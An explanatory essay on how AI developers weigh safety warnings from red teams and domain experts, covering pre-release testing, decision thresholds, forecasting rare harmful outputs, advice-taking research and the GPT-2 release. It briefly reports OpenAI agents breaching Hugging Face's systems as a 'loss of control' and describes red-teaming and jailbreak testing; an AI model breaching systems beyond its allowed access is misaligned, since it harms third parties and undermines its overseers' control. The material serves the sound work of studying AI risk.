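# How AI companies weigh safety warnings from red teams and domain experts

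## Who gives warnings, who decides on a launch, and what the evidence can show

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually test a new system before they release it. As part of that testing, people try to make the system misbehave, or judge whether it would hurt its users, and report what they find. Someone else then makes the deployment decision, choosing whether to release, restrict, delay or cancel the system. The warnings that inform this decision range from a measured failure rate to a specialist's remark that something seems wrong. Some come from AI testers, and others from experts in fields such as medicine or road safety.

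The best-known testers are red teams, people whom an organisation assigns to make a system fail or cause harm before real users or attackers do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to attack classified computer systems. According to the paper, few people in AI knew of the practice when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice lost part of its original purpose when AI adopted it. The older exercise challenged the assumptions behind a plan while there was still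 time to change the plan, whereas most AI red teams attack a model that already exists.

### Testers, advisers and decision-makers

Members of an in-house red team know the system well, but they draw their salaries from the company whose launch they may delay. Developers also contract outside testers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it released its model GPT-4o in May 2024.

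OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which outside specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score its answers. For GPT-5, a panel of such specialists devised biological scenarios, ran them on a version of the model that refuses no request, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result.

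A domain expert here means a specialist in the field where an AI system is used, such as a clinician or a child-safety researcher, rather than a specialist in AI. Some are on the developer's staff. Others sit on advisory councils, such as OpenAI's Global Physician Network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which both advise the company on mental health. A council member may comment on policy for months without using the version about to ship.

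A product manager is typically responsible for what a feature does and when it ships, and executives settle questions that product managers cannot. For the most severe risks, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A warning therefore often passes through people who did not run the test before it reaches the person who can act on it.

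### A review before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives a fairly full description of the company's review, including five kinds of test. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please.

1. An offline evaluation is a test on a fixed set of prompts, without real users. OpenAI runs these for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model.
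2. In expert testing, experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks".
3. A safety evaluation checks whether the model's answers stay within the company's limits on harm, for instance when a user asks for help with a crime or writes about suicide.
4. In red teaming, people try to break the safeguards and to find risks that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI reserves it for its most capable models and for products that open up new kinds of risk.
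5. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the company compares their behaviour: how often they press thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer, how much they use the product.

Of these tests, the safety evaluations were launch-blocking in May 2025, meaning that OpenAI had to resolve any problems they found before release. They concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mostly to track progress over time. A staff expert who disliked how the model treated ordinary users had no formal means of stopping a launch. OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as a blocking concern, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an early trial with volunteer users for some launches.

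Later documents seem to add checkpoints around this list rather than replace it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts safeguards by period in a model's life: isolation during research, alignment tests (which check whether the model does what its developers intend) and close monitoring while the company's own staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. These periods divide up the work differently from the list, and an offline evaluation or a red-team exercise could fall in any of them.

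The middle period has become more important because some failures appeared there first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks which, in limited use by staff, failed in new ways that the evaluations before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an even earlier checkpoint. It argues that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration. A warning in late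 2026 may therefore bear on a decision to train a model, or to let staff use it, long before anyone discusses a public launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported in August that the company was revising the framework that governs its most severe risks.

Other large developers appear to work similarly, but there is less public detail about which tests can block what. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated evaluations with manual red teaming by specialist teams, and that much of the testing at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI stays inside the company. She also reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and counts of how often a model refuses may not reveal how the model behaves in real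 situations.

### Warnings about a model and warnings about a setting

Anthropic's point is about longer conversations, but testing differs from use in more ways than conversation length. A system's deployment environment consists of the users, tasks, institutions and connected systems it will run among. A warning can be about the model ("it can produce X") or about the environment ("these users, in this setting, will be harmed by X").

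In an invented case, a hospital plans to give its night nurses an assistant that condenses each patient's chart into half a page. A red teamer finds that the assistant sometimes leaves out an allergy when the chart is very long. This is a warning about the model, and the developer can check it by running a few thousand charts and counting the omissions. A ward pharmacist who has watched the night shift then warns that nurses at handover will read the summary and never open the chart, so a missing allergy will lead to a wrong injection. Running more charts can't confirm or refute this second warning, which is about the environment, because it depends on how the nurses behave.

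A model's error rate may also be a poor guide to the harm it does in use. An omission rate low enough to pass the developer's test may be too high for this ward, while a much worse rate would do no harm in a classroom where students look for the errors. Majumdar and colleagues argue that technical teams are best placed to investigate the model's weaknesses, and that domain specialists can judge what happens in real use. They think current practice leans heavily towards the technical work. OpenAI's 2025 list fits that description fairly well. Only the A/B test puts the new version in front of ordinary users, and it measures what they like and how much they use it, which would not reveal a wrong injection.

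### Ignored, discounted or outweighed

Suppose the hospital switches the assistant on anyway, and a journalist later learns of the pharmacist's report. The hospital may not have ignored the warning, though that would be the natural headline.

A company ignores a warning if nobody with a say in the decision gives it a considered response, as when nobody reads the report or a manager thanks the pharmacist and files it. A company discounts a warning if it responds but gives the warning less weight than the evidence merits, as when the manager reads the report and dismisses it as an anecdote, although the pharmacist had observed thirty handovers. Other reasons outweigh a warning if the decision-makers give it due weight and still find the case for release stronger. For example, the hospital might accept the pharmacist's estimate in full, but also know that tired nurses with paper charts miss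 more allergies than the assistant does. Majumdar and colleagues allow for this last case when they say that organisations need not fix every risk a red team identifies.

From outside, all three cases look alike, because the company received a warning and launched anyway. Telling them apart requires a dated record of four things: the warning as first written, with its evidence and the author's stated confidence; the names of those who received it; their own estimate of the harm after reading it; and the reasons for going ahead, written before the launch. If the estimate is missing, the company probably ignored the warning. If the estimate is far below what the evidence supports, the company discounted the warning. Someone competent has to reassess the evidence to judge whether the estimate was too low, because the record alone can't show that.

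Some records of this kind exist. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to criticise how it had estimated the worst-case risks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for the most severe risks, commits the company to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

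These commitments apply to a narrow range of harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, and its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The pharmacist's warning, about one patient at a time on one ward, would fall outside it. Many warnings from domain experts concern harm on that smaller scale, and whether they get a written answer depends on the organisation's habits.

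### How cases become public

Outsiders see a skewed sample of what happens to warnings. A case usually becomes public because harm occurred or because someone leaked a document or sued.

Lawsuits are valuable because they can force internal documents into the open, but plaintiffs choose the documents that help their claims, and those claims are allegations until a court rules on them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general described the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

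Press reports often rely on unnamed staff, with good reason, since staff may lose their jobs for speaking. But readers cannot tell whether a source attended the meeting or heard about it secondhand, or whether two articles rely on the same person. Even basic facts can remain in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported the disbanding of OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

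Named insiders are easier to assess, though they tend to speak after they have left. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 essay that the company moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson was well placed to know, but a statement about pace and culture does not show what happened to any particular warning. Colleagues who thought the process was sound also had less reason to write an essay.

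Heeded warnings leave much less public evidence than ignored ones. If a tester finds a fault and the engineers repair it, the evidence concerns a version that the public never receives. OpenAI's published contract terms make the outputs of unreleased models confidential and require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. Some do publish, and OpenAI summarises outside tests in the reports that accompany its launches. The news will also cover the cancellation of a flagship model, but not a feature that quietly ships a month late with a safer default.

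Outside access to the internal record has improved a little. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

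The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Conversations and internal messages are probably the best evidence of who ignored whom, and the pilot restricts both.

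### Hindsight, and the share that nobody can compute

Even when the file is complete, knowing the outcome makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Imagine that the pharmacist's note reached the hospital as one of forty, among complaints about slow logins, misspelt drug names and small type. After a patient reacts to an injection, an investigator searches the file for "allergy" and finds a single clear warning, but the manager had to read all forty notes without knowing what to look for. OpenAI likewise judged after rolling back the GPT-4o update that its testers' unease had been "hinting at something important". A fairer test would be to give all forty notes to someone who does not know the outcome and ask which of them should have stopped the launch.

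It is tempting to collect the known cases and work out how often companies ignore warnings. The arithmetic does not allow it. To keep things simple, suppose that companies either ignore a warning or heed it. Let *p* be the true share that they ignore and *s* the share among publicly known cases. Let *a* be the chance that an ignored warning becomes public, and *b* the same chance for a heeded one. Then

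*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*a* / *b*).

If 20 cases are public and the company ignored the warning in 18 of them, *s* is 90%. If ignored and heeded warnings are equally likely to become public, *p* is also 90%. If ignored warnings are 50 times as likely to become public, *p* is about 15%, and at 500 times it is below 2%. The 20 cases are consistent with all three values of *p*. Estimating *a* and *b* would require the full list of warnings or a representative sample of it, which outsiders don't have.

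The distortion could also go in the other direction, because companies have a motive to publicize the launches they stopped, and an ignored warning may never become known if the harm is slow or spread across many users. If heeded warnings were more likely to become public, the true share would be higher than 90%.

There is also no agreed way to count warnings. If ten testers report the same flaw, that could count as one warning or ten, and it is unclear whether a remark in a meeting counts at all. California's figure of 80 is a count of incidents, some of which may have followed several warnings and others none.

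## How much weight a warning deserves and how much people give it

Anyone who accuses a company of discounting a warning needs some idea of how much weight the warning was due. Decision theory has a simple answer for a simple case. Let *p* be the probability that a system will do a particular harm if it goes out on schedule, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of holding the system back until engineers have removed the fault, in the same units as *L*. Delay is right when

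*p* × *L* > *C*,

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

The pharmacist warned that nurses who rely on the hospital assistant's summaries will miss an allergy. If a serious injury would be 20 times as bad as a three-month delay, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A manager who puts the probability of an injury at 2% should switch the assistant on, and one who puts it at 8% should wait, even if they agree about how bad an injury or a delay would be.

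If the assistant would catch allergies that tired nurses miss on paper, delaying it causes injuries, which *C* should include along with lost revenue. The rule also assumes that the delay fixes the fault. If three months of work have only an even chance of fixing it, the delay averts half as much harm and the threshold doubles to 10%. There is usually also an option between full delay and full release. Starting on one ward might cost a tenth as much as delaying everywhere and still avert half of the expected harm, in which case it beats an immediate full launch once *p* exceeds 1%. The manager who puts *p* at 2% should therefore start with one ward even before anyone gives a warning.

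### What a single warning adds

The value of a warning depends on how often the same person would have warned about a harmless system. Let the hit rate *h* be the chance that the pharmacist warns if the assistant is going to injure someone, and let the false-alarm rate *f* be the chance that she warns if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

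odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (*h* / *f*).

Say the manager starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The pharmacist has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so her warning multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. That is above the 5% threshold, so one warning from a fairly reliable person reverses the decision.

Among a thousand such hospitals, the assistant would injure someone in 20, and the pharmacists would warn in 16 of those. They would also warn in 196 of the other 980, so only 16 of the 212 warnings, or 7.5%, would be correct. The manager should delay after a warning even though the odds are about twelve to one that nothing would have happened. Most delays at a hospital that follows this rule will therefore turn out to have been unnecessary, which is not evidence against the rule or the pharmacist. The absence of a warning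 is also informative, since only 4 of the 788 hospitals without one would have had an injury, about 0.5%.

How much the warning should raise the probability depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At a 50% rate, the same warning would raise it only to about 3%, and the launch should go ahead. At 5%, the warning would raise it to about 25%. With these stakes and an 80% hit rate, the warning no longer changes the decision if the false-alarm rate is above roughly 31%. Nobody knows a real tester's rates that precisely, but a manager who has worked with the tester for years can usually tell whether the false-alarm rate is closer to 5% or 50%.

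Suppose a nurse then raises the same concern. She has watched different shifts, has not spoken to the pharmacist and is just as reliable. The odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 49, and the probability rises to about 25%. If the nurse had only read the pharmacist's note and passed it on, she would probably have done so whether or not the assistant was dangerous. If the chance of her doing so was 95% with a dangerous assistant and 90% with a safe one, the odds would multiply by only 1.06, and the probability would rise from 7.5% to 7.9%. Real cases mostly fall between these two. Ten red-teamers who all try the same published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) provide little more evidence than one. Even the pharmacist and the nurse may make the same error, for instance if the ward they both watched was unusually short of staff.

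### From a few hundred tests to millions of uses

The manager may have test results to consider alongside the warnings. Suppose the developer ran 300 charts through the assistant and found no missing allergy. The true failure rate could still be 1%, because an assistant that dropped an allergy from 1% of charts would produce 300 clean results in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At a 1% rate, a hospital group that produces a thousand summaries a night could have ten omissions each night. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials, and even those would help only if the test charts resembled the charts on the wards. Small user trials, including the A/B tests that companies run before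 a launch, have the same weakness.

Red-team results need a correction in the other direction. If testers break a model's safeguards on 30 of 100 attempts, the 30% rate applies to people who are trying hard to break them. If one user in 10,000 tried as hard and as skilfully, 3 conversations in 100,000 would go wrong, or 300 in ten million. How much those 300 failures matter depends on *L*. They would matter little if the model only wrote rude limericks, but even one could matter a great deal if it gave someone a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

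*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to assess rare failures than counting how many appear in a test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses today may draw a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper calls a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two sets of 300 prompts can both show no failures even though the worst prompt in one set produces the behaviour once in ten million attempts and the worst in the other once in fifty. A pass-or-fail count would miss this difference, although only the second set is cause for concern.

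The method estimates the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test set, keeps the ten highest, and extrapolates from them to the worst prompt that a much larger number of users would send. It first turns each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end of such scores:

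log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, and *a* (a negative number) and *b* come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores. The worst prompt in *n* is roughly the one that a share of 1/*n* exceeds. Putting 1/*n* in place of *S*(*ψ*) gives its score, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and undoing the first step turns this score back into a probability.

Invented figures show how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the straight line it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen none succeed would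 have reason to worry about a launch to 100,000 users.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two commercial models from 2024 and their untuned versions. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to predict 90,000. An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error before a launch. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

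A tenfold error is still large for a manager whose threshold is 5%. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

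The same experiments showed that harm can become likely even when no single prompt is especially risky. If *n* users each send one prompt and each prompt has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000 and there are 100,000 users, that chance is 63%.

The method assumes that people will use the system much as the testers did, but attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues studied changes only in the number of prompts, not in the kind, and their simulated launches were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real services handle billions of requests a day. Red teams instead search for failures deliberately, but Jones and colleagues point out that an optimised attack can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss a common failure by looking in the wrong place. Because both approaches test prompts,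 neither addresses the pharmacist's worry about nurses.

### How far people move towards advice

So much for the weight a warning deserves. Psychologists have measured how much weight people actually give to advice, though mostly with trivia questions. Their usual measure, the weight of advice, is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the manager starts at 2%, the pharmacist says 12%, and the manager ends at 5%, the manager has moved 3 of the 10 percentage points between them, so the weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the manager's estimate doesn't change and 1 if the manager adopts the pharmacist's figure.

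Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this weight in three studies, and in a fourth measured how much people would pay for advice. They found that people trust their own opinion more than an adviser's. In the first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and gave the advice a mean weight of 0.29. People could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both. Advisers also seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one, which would put a tester at a disadvantage if their first warning turned out to be wrong.

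In a follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students answered 15 questions about dates, then saw each question again with another student's estimate and could revise their answers. Each final answer with a smaller error than average earned a bonus, so they had a reason to use the advice well. The mean weight they gave the other student's estimate was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The paper's sample screen asks when the Suez Canal opened, with 1905 as the student's own guess and 1830 as the adviser's. The average of the two is 1867.5, less than two years from the true date of 1869. A student who moved only 27% of the way toward the adviser's guess would answer 1885, which is 16 years off.

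Averaging works because two people's errors often fall on opposite sides of the truth. When two people are equally informed and guess independently, each should therefore move about 50% of the way toward the other's guess, and researchers treat anything well below that as a mistake. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 39% of the way on average. They moved 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. These figures may be somewhat high, because the pattern of results suggests that studies finding low weights were less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowers the figure for apparently good advisers to 41%. The accuracy of the advice did not independently predict how far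 people moved, although the researchers could code accuracy for only about a third of the results.

A manager who gives a warning nearly half the weight can still make the wrong launch decision. Suppose the pharmacist knows everything the manager knows, has also watched thirty handovers, and correctly puts the probability of an injury at 7.5%. A manager who starts at 2% and moves 39% of the way to the pharmacist's estimate ends at about 4.1%. One who regards the pharmacist as an expert and moves 48% of the way ends at 4.6%. Both are under the 5% threshold, so both switch the assistant on, as would a manager who moved exactly halfway. Averaging suits two people who each have part of the evidence, but if one of them has all of it, the other should adopt that person's estimate.

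The averages also don't show how individuals behave. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick found that weights cluster at 0, about 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) model advice-taking in two stages. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. If managers behave this way, a mean weight of 0.39 could describe an organisation in which some managers listen to testers and others ignore them.

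Yaniv's explanation for the discounting is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can only guess at the adviser's. This would fit his finding that students who knew more about history discounted advice more heavily, since they had more reasons to recall. It also suggests that a tester will do better with transcripts and observations than with a severity score. A harder problem for testers is that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. In one of Yaniv's examples, you guess that a place is 10 miles away. An adviser who says 15 will probably shift your estimate a little, while one who says 80 makes you wonder which of you has made a mistake. A red-teamer who has found something alarming is in the second adviser's position, because her estimate is far from what everyone at the launch meeting believes.

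Adding advisers helps less than it should. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. That would be roughly right for ten testers who repeat one finding, but it is wrong for the pharmacist and the independent nurse. In the worked example, it would mean ignoring the difference between 7.5% and 25%.

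An adviser's manner also affects how much weight people give a warning. *Trust is a two way street*, a 2025 paper on what makes advisers persuasive, notes that people take high confidence as a sign of accuracy when they can't check the advice. A specialist who says "about 8%, but I have only seen one ward" is therefore at a disadvantage against a colleague who is sure the system is fine.

### Advice to people with power

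The person who decides on a launch usually outranks the person who warns. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of how power relates to taking advice. The first was a field survey of 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. They rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. The other three were a laboratory task that measured power and two experiments that manipulated it. In all four, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement, and in the last study their final answers were also less accurate. The survey alone can't show that power caused the difference, since people who ignore advice might be better at getting promoted, but the experiments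 can test this because they manipulated power.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, tested whether people who feel powerful still discount advice when it comes from an expert. In their basic procedure, students guessed the weight of people in photographs, then wrote four or five sentences about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or, in the control group, a trip to the supermarket. They then guessed again after seeing another person's estimate, which was always within 5% of the true weight. Participants who had written about having power ignored the estimate completely on 65.6% of their guesses, compared with 34.2% for the control group and 25.7% for those who had written about lacking power.

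Two further experiments told participants how good their adviser was. The table gives the share of guesses on which they ignored the advice completely.

| Task and adviser | High power | Low power |
|---|---|---|
| Money in a jar, inexperienced adviser | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Money in a jar, experienced adviser | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Weight from a photograph, average adviser | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Weight from a photograph, adviser in the top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

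Only participants in the low-power group listened more to better advisers. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people see experts as rivals, since powerful participants who received expert advice also scored higher on a short questionnaire about competitiveness. In a fourth experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to feel cooperative towards the adviser, and powerful participants then gave experts' advice more weight than novices'.

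These numbers should be treated with caution. Effects this large from a few sentences of writing are surprising, and many experiments from that period that used similar prompts to put people in a state of mind have failed to replicate. In the jar experiment, the crucial difference between the two groups' response to experience just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .056). Harvard also revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which she denies, in four papers other than this one. See and colleagues provide firmer support for the general claim that power reduces advice-taking, because they reached it separately and partly outside the laboratory.

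### Troubled projects and lucky escapes

Running a software project is closer to deciding on a launch than guessing weights is. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) examines the "deaf effect", in which the person in charge of a project carries on despite a report that it is in trouble. In a role-playing experiment, participants who received such a report were less willing to continue the project when the person reporting the trouble had more credibility.

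People also take warnings less seriously after escaping harm by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA staff and contractors rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by chance. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In further studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier course than people who didn't, because the danger felt smaller.

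An AI company that has launched five times over its testers' objections without visible harm is in much the same position. Those launches are weak evidence that the objections were exaggerated. If each launch had carried a 7.5% chance of serious harm, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that all five went well.

### Laboratory guesses and launch decisions

The weight of 0.39 may not apply to executives weighing a safety warning. In the usual experiment, an anonymous stranger supplies a single number, the question has a known answer, and nobody profits from one answer rather than another. An executive can question a tester, ask to see the logs or commission another test. She may also have already announced the launch date, which gives her a reason to want the warning to be wrong. Few of the experiments include a comparable incentive.

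Bailey and colleagues found that when people are not told how good an adviser is, they give more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective questions than on questions of fact. The future harm from a new product is very uncertain, so real decision-makers might be more receptive to advice than students guessing dates. An interest in launching on time would make them less receptive, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect at an AI company. The researchers who could measure it have little contact with each other. Kämmer, in *Behavioral and organizational research on advice-based decision making*, describes a review of 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 that found two distinct literatures, one on behaviour and one on organisations.

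Laboratory studies also measure estimates, while a launch is a decision. A manager can raise her estimate of the risk a lot and still launch because it remains below her threshold, or raise it slightly and delay because it was already close. The direction of the errors probably carries over best to launch decisions. People tend to trust their own view too much, and more so when they have power or when the warning is far from what they believe. Interviews with red-teamers are less controlled but show more directly what organisations do with findings.

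### Good reasons to discount a warning

Some discounting of advice is sound. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting looks irrational only in the laboratory, because people who trust too easily in ordinary life can come to serious harm. Executives hear from consultants, rivals' friends and anxious colleagues, and it would be foolish to move halfway towards each one's view.

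The most common sound reason to launch despite a warning is a low base rate. If the prior probability of the harm is 0.1% instead of 2%, the pharmacist's warning raises it only to 0.4%, far below the 5% threshold. The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate would have to exceed 50 to change the decision. Many warnings about exotic harms have similarly low base rates, so a manager may take one seriously and still launch. For the worst harms, however, *L* may be thousands of times *C*, which lowers the threshold far below 0.4%.

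A poor track record is another sound reason to give a warning less weight, because it suggests a high false-alarm rate. If a tester objects to three out of every four harmless launches, their next objection is almost no evidence of danger. People learn to disregard such alarms, sometimes with serious consequences. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

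Warning less often is not enough by itself. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved decisions and led people to follow the advice more often. This is an argument for AI testers to say "8%" instead of "unsafe", although a road crew learns within hours whether the forecast was right, while an AI company may wait years.

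Track records are also hard to score. A warning that engineers act on will look false afterwards, because the harm never comes. A warning that managers override will also look false if no harm follows, and when the probability of harm is 7.5%, none will follow more than nine times in ten. A manager who counts every harmless launch as a false alarm will greatly overestimate the testers' false-alarm rate. It would be fairer to score testers on whether the fault they described exists, which engineers can often check, not on whether it hurt anyone.

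A tester may lose nothing when a launch slips but feel responsible if someone is hurt, so it makes sense for her to warn at a lower probability than the company should act on. If she objects whenever the risk exceeds 1%, a manager whose threshold is 5% learns little from her objection. A stated probability helps here too, because the manager can compare it with her own threshold. But executives can also weigh the consequences wrongly. If a company expects to bear only a quarter of the harm, with users bearing the rest, its private threshold will be 20% when the right one is 5%. It could fully accept the pharmacist's estimate of 7.5%, launch anyway, and sincerely report that other considerations outweighed the warning.

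### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

The best-known case of an allegedly excessive warning in AI is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but declined to release it in full because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It first published only a much smaller version, then larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November.

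Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, perhaps for publicity, and complained that other researchers could not examine the model or build defences against it. In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the full-size model, which they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. When OpenAI released its own full-size model, it reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Much larger models have since been in general use for years, and the fear of GPT-2 in particular now seems dated.

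The absence of serious misuse is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems. In surveys by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, so the model had at least some of the ability that worried OpenAI. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse it, or those who did found it cheaper to write their own spam. The nine-month delay may also have given others time to prepare, as OpenAI had hoped. And if the right estimate in February had been an 8% chance of serious misuse, the most likely outcome would still have been none.

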